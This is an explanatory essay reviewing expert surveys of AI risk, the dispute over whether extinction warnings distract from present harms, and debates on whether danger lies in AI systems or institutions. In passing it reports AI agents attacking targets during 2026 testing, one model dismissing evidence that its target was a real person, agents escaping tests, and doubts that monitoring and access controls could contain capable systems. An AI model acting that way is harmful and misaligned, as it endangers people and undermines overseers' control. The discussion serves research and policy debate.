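*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, most often at the Pentagon, and their median service was ten years.

Each respondent chose what they saw as the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security. Most (72%) chose misuse by adversaries, for example to build biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second with 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI tied for third, with 39% each.

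Asking about threats to national security makes answers about misuse more likely. An official whose job is to watch China will think of China, and may never think of AI risks in a welfare office or a call centre.

The same people took loss of control seriously. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and 87% of them put it at 10% or more. But they disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers running from 15% to 75%. Their median forecast for when AI would have human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field was 2032, though a few dismissed such forecasts as hype to attract investors.

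They were much less pessimistic about deaths. Only 26% saw a chance of 10% or more that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%. Someone who answered 33% to the question about control and 3% to the one about 10 million deaths must believe that fewer than one in ten losses of control would lead to that many deaths.

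This is the clearest difference between these practitioners and alignment researchers such as Carlsmith, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The wording may explain part of the difference, because "outside human control" could describe either an AI agent that breaks out of a test for an hour or one that nobody can ever stop. Some respondents were thinking of a more gradual process, in which an organisation hands over one task after another until its staff lose the skills to do the work themselves.

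The answers also came too early to reflect the summer's attacks by AI agents during testing, which OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed between 21 July and 4 August.

IST also emphasised that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. In the foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired general, and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, call this a majority of respondents. But only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a definite answer to both questions, so 61% is about 34 people. IST recorded the answers as ranges, and 16% of the 56 chose the same range for both, so only 45%, or about 25 people, clearly put the risk above their own limit.

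### The rules and safeguards practitioners favour

Of the respondents, 96% wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% opposed letting AI autonomously control the systems that transmit nuclear warnings and orders. Fewer supported limits on uses of AI that armed forces might want every day. A ban on lethal autonomy without human authorisation was supported by 56%, and a red line against AI in mass surveillance by 52%. These two limits resemble those Anthropic tried to keep in its dealings with the Pentagon, so a slim majority of a group with long government experience agreed with the company in principle.

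IST's report gives two sets of figures for respondents' confidence in measures to prevent a catastrophe. A summary lists 79% for testing and evaluation and 74% for technical safeguards, but the detailed results, under Finding 33, list 74% and 69%. The lower figures are better to quote because the report defines them as the share of respondents who rated a measure four or five out of five for effectiveness. The summary may have left out people who answered "unsure", which would raise the percentages.

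The summary and the detailed results both rank testing first and international coordination last. The summary gives coordination 44%, while the detailed results report only a wide spread of opinion. Yet 61% of respondents wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10% opposed this. These answers are compatible because a person can want a treaty and still doubt that rivals would keep it. Some respondents raised this enforcement problem.

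Respondents also had faith in testing, but in their written answers they complained that the government cannot test AI systems independently and has to rely on what companies tell it.

Smaller groups answered questions about their own specialities:

- On nuclear weapons, half of 42 respondents thought the risks of bringing AI into command and control outweighed the benefits, and 21% took a positive view. Their leading worries were wrong or ambiguous AI recommendations and automation bias, at 62% each. Confidence-building measures had 72% support, well ahead of informal norms at 26%. Some feared that a weak state would build an automatic retaliation system that malfunctioned.
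- On cybersecurity, 57% of 42 respondents expected AI to favour attackers, although 88% also expected it to improve defence significantly. None was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its limits. Some form of regulatory standard had 93% support, but respondents split over whether it should apply to the whole economy or vary by industry.
- On chemical and biological weapons, 52% of 25 respondents thought AI favoured attackers, and 12% thought it favoured defenders. Biology worried them more than chemistry.

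In a group of 25, one person changes the result by four percentage points. Small differences in the main survey also call for caution. When IST asked about the balance between speed and safety, 38% wanted an even balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. IST describes this as a slight tilt towards caution, but only about three more people leaned towards safety than towards speed.

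Many foreign policy experts also doubt that countries will coordinate on AI. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, collected 362 responses from such experts for the Council on Foreign Relations between April and June 2026. More than 80% expected the world's AI rules to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035, and only 5% thought that domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. Respondents considered a deal between the United States and China the most likely route to a binding global agreement. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent.

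### How a $100 billion loss counts as a catastrophe

The research group MIT FutureTech led the larger of the two studies, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk and give reasons, read the other experts' anonymised comments, and can then change their ratings. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

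The panel considered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, the expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations would carry on as before, and then assuming that both would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

The surveyed experts' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if nothing changed, and above 10% for five if precautions were taken.

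| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | Chance with precautions | Experts in this area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| Environmental harm | Above 10% | 12% | 34 |
| Inequality and unemployment | Above 10% | 11% | 66 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% | 125 |
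| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |

The first five rows are the risks that stayed above 10%.

These numbers are less alarming given how broadly Saeri and colleagues defined "catastrophic". The term covered more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of over $100 billion, the global collapse of democracy or a worldwide loss of privacy. Hurricane Katrina would have qualified, since it did about $125 billion of damage in 2005. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

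An economist who expects AI to cost workers $100 billion in wages, less than 1% of what Americans earn in a year, could therefore give the same answer as an alignment researcher who expects a million deaths. The study is useful for seeing which risks experts consider serious, but it is a poor guide to how many deaths they expect.

The risks also cannot be added together, because they can overlap. A single cyberattack could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics at once. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If all 18 figures described the same event, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined estimate and warn readers not to infer one.

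The categories also don't separate the two sides of the debate. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from a malicious person, a misaligned system or a malfunction. A security scholar and an alignment researcher could both rate it highly even if they disagreed about the cause. Three of the five other risks that stayed above 10% are mainly social or environmental.

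The experts expected modest precautions to cut the risk from competitive dynamics by more than half. This need not contradict the argument that rivalry is especially hard to restrain, because the second scenario assumes that governments and organisations take those precautions. Scholars of structural risk mainly doubt that rivals would take them.

The panel of AI specialists gave the most responsibility for preventing harm to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It considered users and the wider public the most exposed to harm but gave them much less responsibility for preventing it.

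### Who answered, and who paid

IST recruited people through its own contacts and asked them to suggest others. It invited 350 people, and about a third completed the survey. People who already worry about AI probably had more reason to spend up to 50 minutes on it, even with a $150 payment.

Of the 111 people who took part, 26% put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more. If only 13% of the 239 who did not take part would have given such an answer, the share for all 350 would be about 17%. Even a random sample of 111 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, and no formula gives the margin for a sample of contacts.

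The Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, supported this project and launched it with IST in October 2025. As a campaigning organisation, it has an interest in high estimates of danger. But two of the survey's four authors work for the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in such questions, and some results, including the low estimates of extinction, do little to help the campaign. If the sponsor influenced the survey, it most likely did so through the choice of questions, several of which concern loss of control and acceptable levels of catastrophe.

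The MIT study has similar problems. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for it and reviewed the design, but had no say in the analysis. The researchers could track invitations to 826 people, 20% of whom took part. Other participants nominated themselves through a public form. North Americans and Europeans made up 79% of those who gave a region.

Saeri and colleagues sorted participants by employer and area of expertise, not by academic discipline. About 45% worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies, but the university employees could be political scientists or engineers. Saeri's co-authors, many of whom also served on the panel, include Daniel Schiff, who studied the liar's dividend; a researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning of extinction; and Tkeshelashvili, the lead author of the IST survey. The two studies are therefore not quite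 independent, and the groups they might help to compare share members.

Specialists may also give higher estimates than other informed people. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while forecasters with strong records put it at about 0.4%. The forecasters earned their records on questions that resolved within a few years, so nobody knows whether they are also better at predicting decades ahead.

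### Disagreement among AI researchers

Many computer scientists do not belong in the camp worried about existential threats, although people who write about two camps tend to put them there. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which suggests that existential threats are not their main concern.

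*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at practically zero. The AI experts in that survey fell into two clusters, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. This is close to Farrell and Shalizi's dispute with the alignment researchers, but here the disagreement is within a single field.

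People who study existential risk from AI also disagree about how a catastrophe would happen. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, researchers considered five scenarios, including war and deliberate misuse, and disagreed considerably about which was most likely. Some alignment researchers therefore fear the same events as security scholars do.

The wording of a question can change experts' answers, even within one field. In a 2023 survey by the research project AI Impacts, the AI researchers who answered gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A separate group was asked how likely it was that humans' inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and gave a median of 10%. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, which includes it, but mentioning a cause seems to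 have made the outcome easier to imagine.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, refused to take part in the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. His objection is reasonable, but if other sceptics also refuse, the results will look even more alarming.

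The table puts the main estimates side by side.

| Event | Who answered | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control | Security practitioners (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | Ten years | Median 33% |
| AI causes a catastrophe with over 10 million deaths | The same practitioners | 2050 | 26% of them said 10% or more |
| AI causes human extinction | The same practitioners | 50 years | Most said below 1% |
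| AI pursuing its own goals causes a million deaths, a $100 billion loss or comparable harm | AI risk specialists (Saeri and colleagues) | 2030 | Average about 17% |
| AI causes extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human power | AI researchers (AI Impacts) | None | Median 5% |

The events differ too much for the last column to show that security practitioners fear AI more than the people who build it. The fourth row is also an average, which a few very high answers can pull up. In the AI Impacts survey, the average was about 16%, three times the median.

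### The missing poll of international relations scholars

Most of IST's respondents were officials or former officials, and scholars may view AI differently. The two groups differed over China in William & Mary's *Ivory Tower Survey 2012* (2012), where 42% of policymakers listed its rise among the most important foreign policy problems facing the United States, compared with 32% of scholars.

The best source on scholars' opinions is the Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project, also at William & Mary, a university in Virginia. For its short polls, the project tries to contact every international relations scholar at an American university or college. For *Snap Poll 24 Report*, Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues (2026) wrote to 6,088 scholars in March 2026 and heard from 949.

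TRIP's response rate was only 15.6%, about half of IST's. But TRIP has a record of whom it invited, so its researchers can check which groups are underrepresented. Women, for example, made up 30% of respondents and 34% of the profession. IST cannot check this because nobody has a complete list of national security practitioners.

The March poll was about the war with Iran and had no question on AI. *Snap Poll 19 Report* (Tierney, 2024) introduces an earlier poll, which covered campus protests, trade, nuclear use, Ukraine and the American election. Jones, Lynch and Telhami did ask scholars of the Middle East about AI's role in the classroom.

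The Council on Foreign Relations survey comes closer, but only 28% of the 232 people who named their field (about 65 people) worked in international relations or security studies, and Brandt and Segal do not report their answers separately. Many of the experts surveyed were concerned about loss of control because they thought it, like several other military AI risks, made conflict between great powers more likely.

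Their survey also shows how the make-up of a sample can determine the overall result. Overall, 54% expected dozens of states and other organisations to be able to build the most advanced AI by 2035, while 46% expected only two or three to be able to. But 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or older, and only about a third of that group expected so few. Among the 129 respondents aged 35 to 64, about 57% did, so a younger sample would have reversed the result.

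International relations scholars are also a varied group. In TRIP's March poll, only 26% named international security as their main research area. The scholars who write about military AI may be no more typical of their profession than alignment researchers are of computer science. TRIP collected its answers about Iran in three days, so it could quickly ask other scholars whether they also rank misuse first and what they think "outside human control" means.

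## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many of the experts in those surveys worried about several kinds of danger at once. Critics of the alignment account doubt that voters and governments can do the same. They argue that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and mass surveillance. The argument has three steps:

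1. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes up a large share of them.
3. Governments therefore do less about present harms than they otherwise would.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) explains how talk of extinction could distract from present harms. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what to worry about, so public discussion tends to settle on one subject. Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which is so unlikely that preparing for it gets little money. They don't want research on existential risk to stop, but they object to making the risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

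The limits in step 1 are real, but time spent on extinction could come out of time spent on tax policy or football rather than on AI's present harms. Worry about one danger of AI could also make people more alert to the others. The effect may differ for public concern, for laws and money, and for who counts as an expert.

### What extinction headlines do to public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI as a threat to humanity, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that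 the tone would be the same across topics.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various harms. Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first study that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so they added separate questions about each harm's likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened.

| Effect of the extinction headlines on | Study 1 (3,000 people, US) | Study 2 (3,000 people, US and UK) | Study 3 (4,800 people, US) |
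|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark results that were still statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction, about three would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold even if the headlines had no effect.

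Only one of the last three rows contains a negative number, though all three should if extinction headlines distracted people from present harms. That number, a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the fall did not recur in the larger Study 3. Participants in Study 3 also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and rated the two about equally serious if they happened.

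This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or job losses, at least in the short run. But participants could give every harm a high score, whereas a front page has limited space, so five extinction stories push out five others. The experiments also tested the effect of a single short reading, not of years of coverage, and did not test how ministers or foundations set priorities.

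A LessWrong post, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, treats the result as refuting the whole claim that existential risks distract from immediate harms. Hoes is more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

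Research on other dangers covers longer periods. Psychologists call the idea that one worry displaces another the "finite pool of worry", and the pandemic offered a natural test of it. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants rated it a bigger threat than Covid-19. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites other studies in which climate worry fell during the pandemic, as did online discussion of climate change and attention to news about it. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes a rival hypothesis, that worry spreads from one danger to the next. People may also read and talk about a problem less while staying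 just as concerned about it, and politicians may notice the drop in discussion more than the continued concern.

### News coverage, laws and money

Extinction has not dominated news coverage of AI. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to identify 47,731 negative effects of AI in about 16,300 articles. Societal risks were mentioned most often, followed by risks to legal rights. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risks. The sample left out many articles behind paywalls, and a count of mentions does not show which stories were most prominent. Even so, the period includes the spring of 2023, when the open letter calling for a pause put extinction in the headlines.

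Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examined the policy version of the argument most closely. They list four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
- It helps companies steer public debate towards the future.
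- It leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would harm work on present problems. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Joe Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept some trade-offs exist.

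One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. Their reasoning does not depend on his affiliation, but it has a gap. They show that governments kept acting on present harms, but the critics claim that governments would have done more without the talk of extinction. Suppose a legislature passed six bills on present harms last year and eight this year. If it would have passed ten this year without that talk, the talk prevented two bills even though the total rose. To test the critics' claim, researchers would have to compare similar legislatures that heard more and less about extinction.

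A study of US Senate hearings suggests that ideas other than extinction may be distracting from present harms. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Two of the hearings were about present problems, namely journalism and election deepfakes. Leach found that three ideas drew attention away from present harms: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that America has to build it in keeping with its own values and ahead of its rivals. Senators often repeated the companies' hopes about curing cancer but left out the companies' caveats. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he dismissed a pause as unrealistic because developers were in a "gold rush". Leach's reading is interpretive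 and covers one subcommittee, but she is a critic of the industry with no obvious reason to excuse talk of extinction.

Critics have a better case in Britain. Rishi Sunak's November 2023 international summit concentrated on extreme risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords later warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. In February 2025 the next government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. Setting bias aside looks like the distraction critics describe, though ministers justified the change mainly by citing crime and national security, not the risk of AI escaping human control.

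It is harder to tell whether talk of extinction diverts money from present harms. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions more than $600 million that went to the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy, an American funder, had directed about $336 million to AI safety by 2023. But in November 2023 ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. A donation to alignment research takes money from work on bias only if the donor would otherwise have funded that work. Open Philanthropy also funded malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, so its money might have gone there instead. The argument that money is diverted is stronger for public research budgets, because a ministry with a fixed sum for AI has to divide it.

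### AlgorithmWatch's objection to the arithmetic

The figure for Open Philanthropy comes from Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), who wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions* for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions. They take long-term risks seriously but reject artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the sole focus. They argue that if people assume AGI is coming, public debate narrows to how to control the AI systems a society will get, leaving out which systems it wants.

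Loi and colleagues mainly criticise longtermism, which they define as the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. Suppose one programme lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and 10 trillion people could live in the future. Its expected benefit is 10 million lives. A second programme is certain to protect one million people from wrongly losing their welfare benefits. The first programme is much better by this calculation, even though its probability is a guess and the second protects people's rights. Loi and colleagues conclude that the two perspectives will stay at odds because "one framework is designed to override the other".

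This is a stronger objection than the usual complaint about scarce attention, because extinction would still come first however large the budget was. But it applies only to people who count future lives in this way. If AI had a 1% chance of killing everybody now alive, the expected number of deaths would be about 80 million without counting future people, and somebody who has never heard of longtermism could find that urgent.

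Loi and colleagues point out that estimates such as the 1% are personal judgements, not observed frequencies like those of coin flips. That is a good reason to distrust precise estimates, but not to treat the chance as zero. They also describe a route to catastrophe that they think longtermists neglect, in which human rights violations weaken democracies, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then cannot deal with an existential threat. If they are right, longtermists have their own reasons to care about present harms.

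### Who counts as an expert

Public worry may be able to grow, but the number of seats at a hearing is limited. Of the 21 witnesses Leach lists, 13 worked or had worked in the technology industry, counting those who also held university posts. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Critics of the industry's claims, such as Gary Marcus and the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell, also testified, but there were fewer of them.

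Loi and colleagues give an example of behind-the-scenes influence. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz as an adviser in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who then became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows access, but it does not show that Heinrich would have chosen different priorities without Katz.

Companies can gain from talk of extinction. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) explains that such talk makes their products sound powerful, attracts investors and recruits, and makes executives look like the people to consult. It also lets companies call for rules on future systems while avoiding questions about copyright, pay and privacy. Swoboda and colleagues reply that tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions, usually by playing risks down. Wealth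 and access probably explain most of the industry's influence, whatever its executives talk about.

The argument returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against personal attacks and thought him well placed to describe what staff at the two companies believe. But some of Coxon's claims lay outside his expertise, and Marcus complained that journalists rarely distinguish between what a source is and isn't qualified to say. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Coxon is a poor example of this, because he had resigned and was accusing his former employers of acting irresponsibly.

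People in poorer countries may find that neither group of experts represents their concerns. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither predictions of doom nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately describes what AI could do in the Global South. Kenya, for example, had misinformation wars before large language models existed.

### Attempts at reconciliation

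Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as bias and unfair treatment, mostly ignore each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from the two fields. They used a language model to classify how each paper dealt with the other field, and checked 272 of the classifications themselves. They found that 95.4% of the papers did not seriously engage with the other field, and only 32 papers attacked it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found a similar separation among 6,442 conference papers, where more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field.

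Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggest managing AI risks the way businesses manage theirs. A chemical company, for example, has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for the day when its whole way of working is no longer viable. Its managers place each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact, then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. Sætra and Danaher tentatively put runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias at very high likelihood and lower impact. A government could then spend money on both, in proportion to the risk each poses.

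The grid would make people state their assumptions, which is useful when so much of the quarrel is about motives. It would not settle where extinction belongs on it, which is most of what they disagree about. Sætra and Danaher also expect some critics to refuse to use it. Critics will not want to fill in a grid with people whose views they reject as strongly as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru do. Bender, a linguist, has said that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms. Gebru, a computer scientist, links the ideas of those who warn of extinction to eugenics.

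Bristow and colleagues question whether there are two sides. People also disagree about open-source models, the power of companies and how far anyone can steer technology, and their answers do not divide neatly into two camps. Both stereotyped camps want stronger regulation and distrust companies' promises. Bristow and colleagues recommend that people publicly acknowledge when they agree with an opponent, and that researchers test disputed claims, as Hoes and Gilardi did. Because the subject was sensitive, Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect individuals.

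Yet agreement on a policy can hide disagreement about its purpose. Both groups might support a law requiring audits of AI systems, but if the auditor can run only 100 tests a year, someone has to decide how many will check for bias in hiring software and how many for sabotage by an AI agent. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour cooperation on shared problems, warn against "false consensus" and leave aside cases where one side's gain is the other's loss.

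Richards and colleagues point out that limiting the release of open models makes sense to someone who fears an AI beyond human control, but could make it harder to keep AI transparent and prevent monopolies. Safeguards can also conflict with one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic language made models more biased against marginalised groups.

Timing can also favour one group over the other, even when nobody intends it. The proposed delay to parts of the EU's AI Act would make job applicants rejected by faulty software wait longer for protection, while the duties for the largest models already apply.

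## Whether the danger lies in AI systems or in institutions

Alignment researchers think a capable AI system with the wrong aims could by itself cause a catastrophe. Many social scientists think such a system could do great harm only if institutions had already failed to test it, restrict its access or stop it. An auditor choosing between checking hiring software for bias and checking an AI agent for sabotage needs a view on this disagreement.

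In *Converging Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists traces much of this disagreement to what people think AI is. People who see it as a mirage think the technology is oversold, and they worry about fraud, wasted investment and systems that don't work. Those who see it as a normal technology compare it to electricity and worry about staff trusting brittle software. Those who see it as an autonomous power expect systems to act on their own, and they worry about losing control.

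Depending on which view they hold, officials might police false claims, retrain agencies or guard data centres. The Federation of American Scientists advises them to ask who or what a proposal treats as the actor, what evidence would count against the proposal, and whether that evidence will arrive in time. The Future of Life Institute funded the project, which mostly sets aside the mirage view after the first chapter. Supporters of that view could fairly complain that this settles part of the argument in advance.

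### The case that institutions set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University give the fullest statement of the normal-technology view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the economy as much as electricity did, but over decades. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. Electricity's large gains took about 40 years because owners first had to rebuild their factories around production lines and change how they hired and trained people.

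Organisations adopt AI most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators add requirements, which gives people time to find problems before a system spreads.

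Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to catastrophe. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but think people can decline to give it power. A company can let an agent open only the files it needs, make its actions reversible, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs like those stock exchanges adopted after the 2010 flash crash. These measures can work even if the agent has bad aims.

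They also expect companies to want such controls, because a badly controlled system makes too many errors to be profitable. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo has been cautious and leads the field, Cruise lost its licence and closed, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after one of the unit's cars killed a pedestrian. These few companies are weak evidence, and Waymo also had an early start and a rich owner.

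Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the risk from an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth, until better measurements settled the question. They would rather spend money on resilience, such as securing hospital computers and screening orders for synthetic DNA, because it helps against attacks by both criminals and AI systems.

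Their essay explicitly leaves out military AI. This is a serious gap, because no regulator has authority over rival armies, and the American use of Maven in the war with Iran suggests that armed forces can adopt AI quickly even when lives are at stake.

### Why capable agents could break the pattern

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users determine the pace of adoption. Doctors started consulting ChatGPT without waiting for hospital boards. In one survey the group cites, 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

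Those surveys count anyone who uses AI at all, so they show little about how much people let it decide. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still signs the prescription. Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

The reply is more convincing when applied to AI companies themselves, which need nobody's permission to use their newest models for research. If those models help to build better ones, which then do the same, capabilities could improve sharply while hospitals are still testing the previous generation. The AI Futures Project expects this loop to begin within two to ten years.

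It also expresses doubt that restrictions alone could contain a system far more capable than the people overseeing it. Ordinary computer security assumes that an organisation's own software, such as its spam filter, is not working against it. An intelligence service cannot assume this about its staff, so it vets their loyalty as well as restricting access to its files. The attacks by AI agents in 2026 provide some evidence for both sides. Better access controls would have kept Mythos 5 off the internet, but the model also found reasons to dismiss good evidence that its target was a real person.

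The AI Futures Project answers the objection that AI risks are "speculative" by pointing out that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. In early 2020, people who waited for proof that Covid-19 would spread globally lost needed time. These comparisons are a good answer to anyone who treats an uncertain risk as zero. But Narayanan and Kapoor also propose precautions, so the practical dispute is mainly about whether governments should restrict developers.

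In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan clarify and qualify their earlier position. They stress that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because attackers do not have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. Safety then depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They still oppose heavy restrictions on releasing models, because rival and open models match the best ones within months.

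If restrictions gain only a few months, Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to concentrate on strengthening defences. They admit that the US government is bad at the patient work this requires across many agencies and with many outside partners. This is the weakest part of their case, because it relies on institutions becoming good at this work.

In July 2026 Narayanan told a conference of AI researchers that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI systems that build their own successors. Even then, he argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the economy would not change overnight. For example, a model that improves itself in a laboratory cannot shorten a clinical trial that needs thousands of patients and many years.

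The qualification still matters because the AI Futures Project predicts self-improvement. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, adds that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, AI will not necessarily keep behaving like earlier inventions.

### Which predictions held in 2026

The prediction of slow economic change has matched the evidence best. The journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks Narayanan and Kapoor underrate AI's dangers, agreed with them in May that American growth was average and unemployment below 5%. The prediction also fits Demirer and colleagues' finding that far more code came with only a modest rise in finished software.

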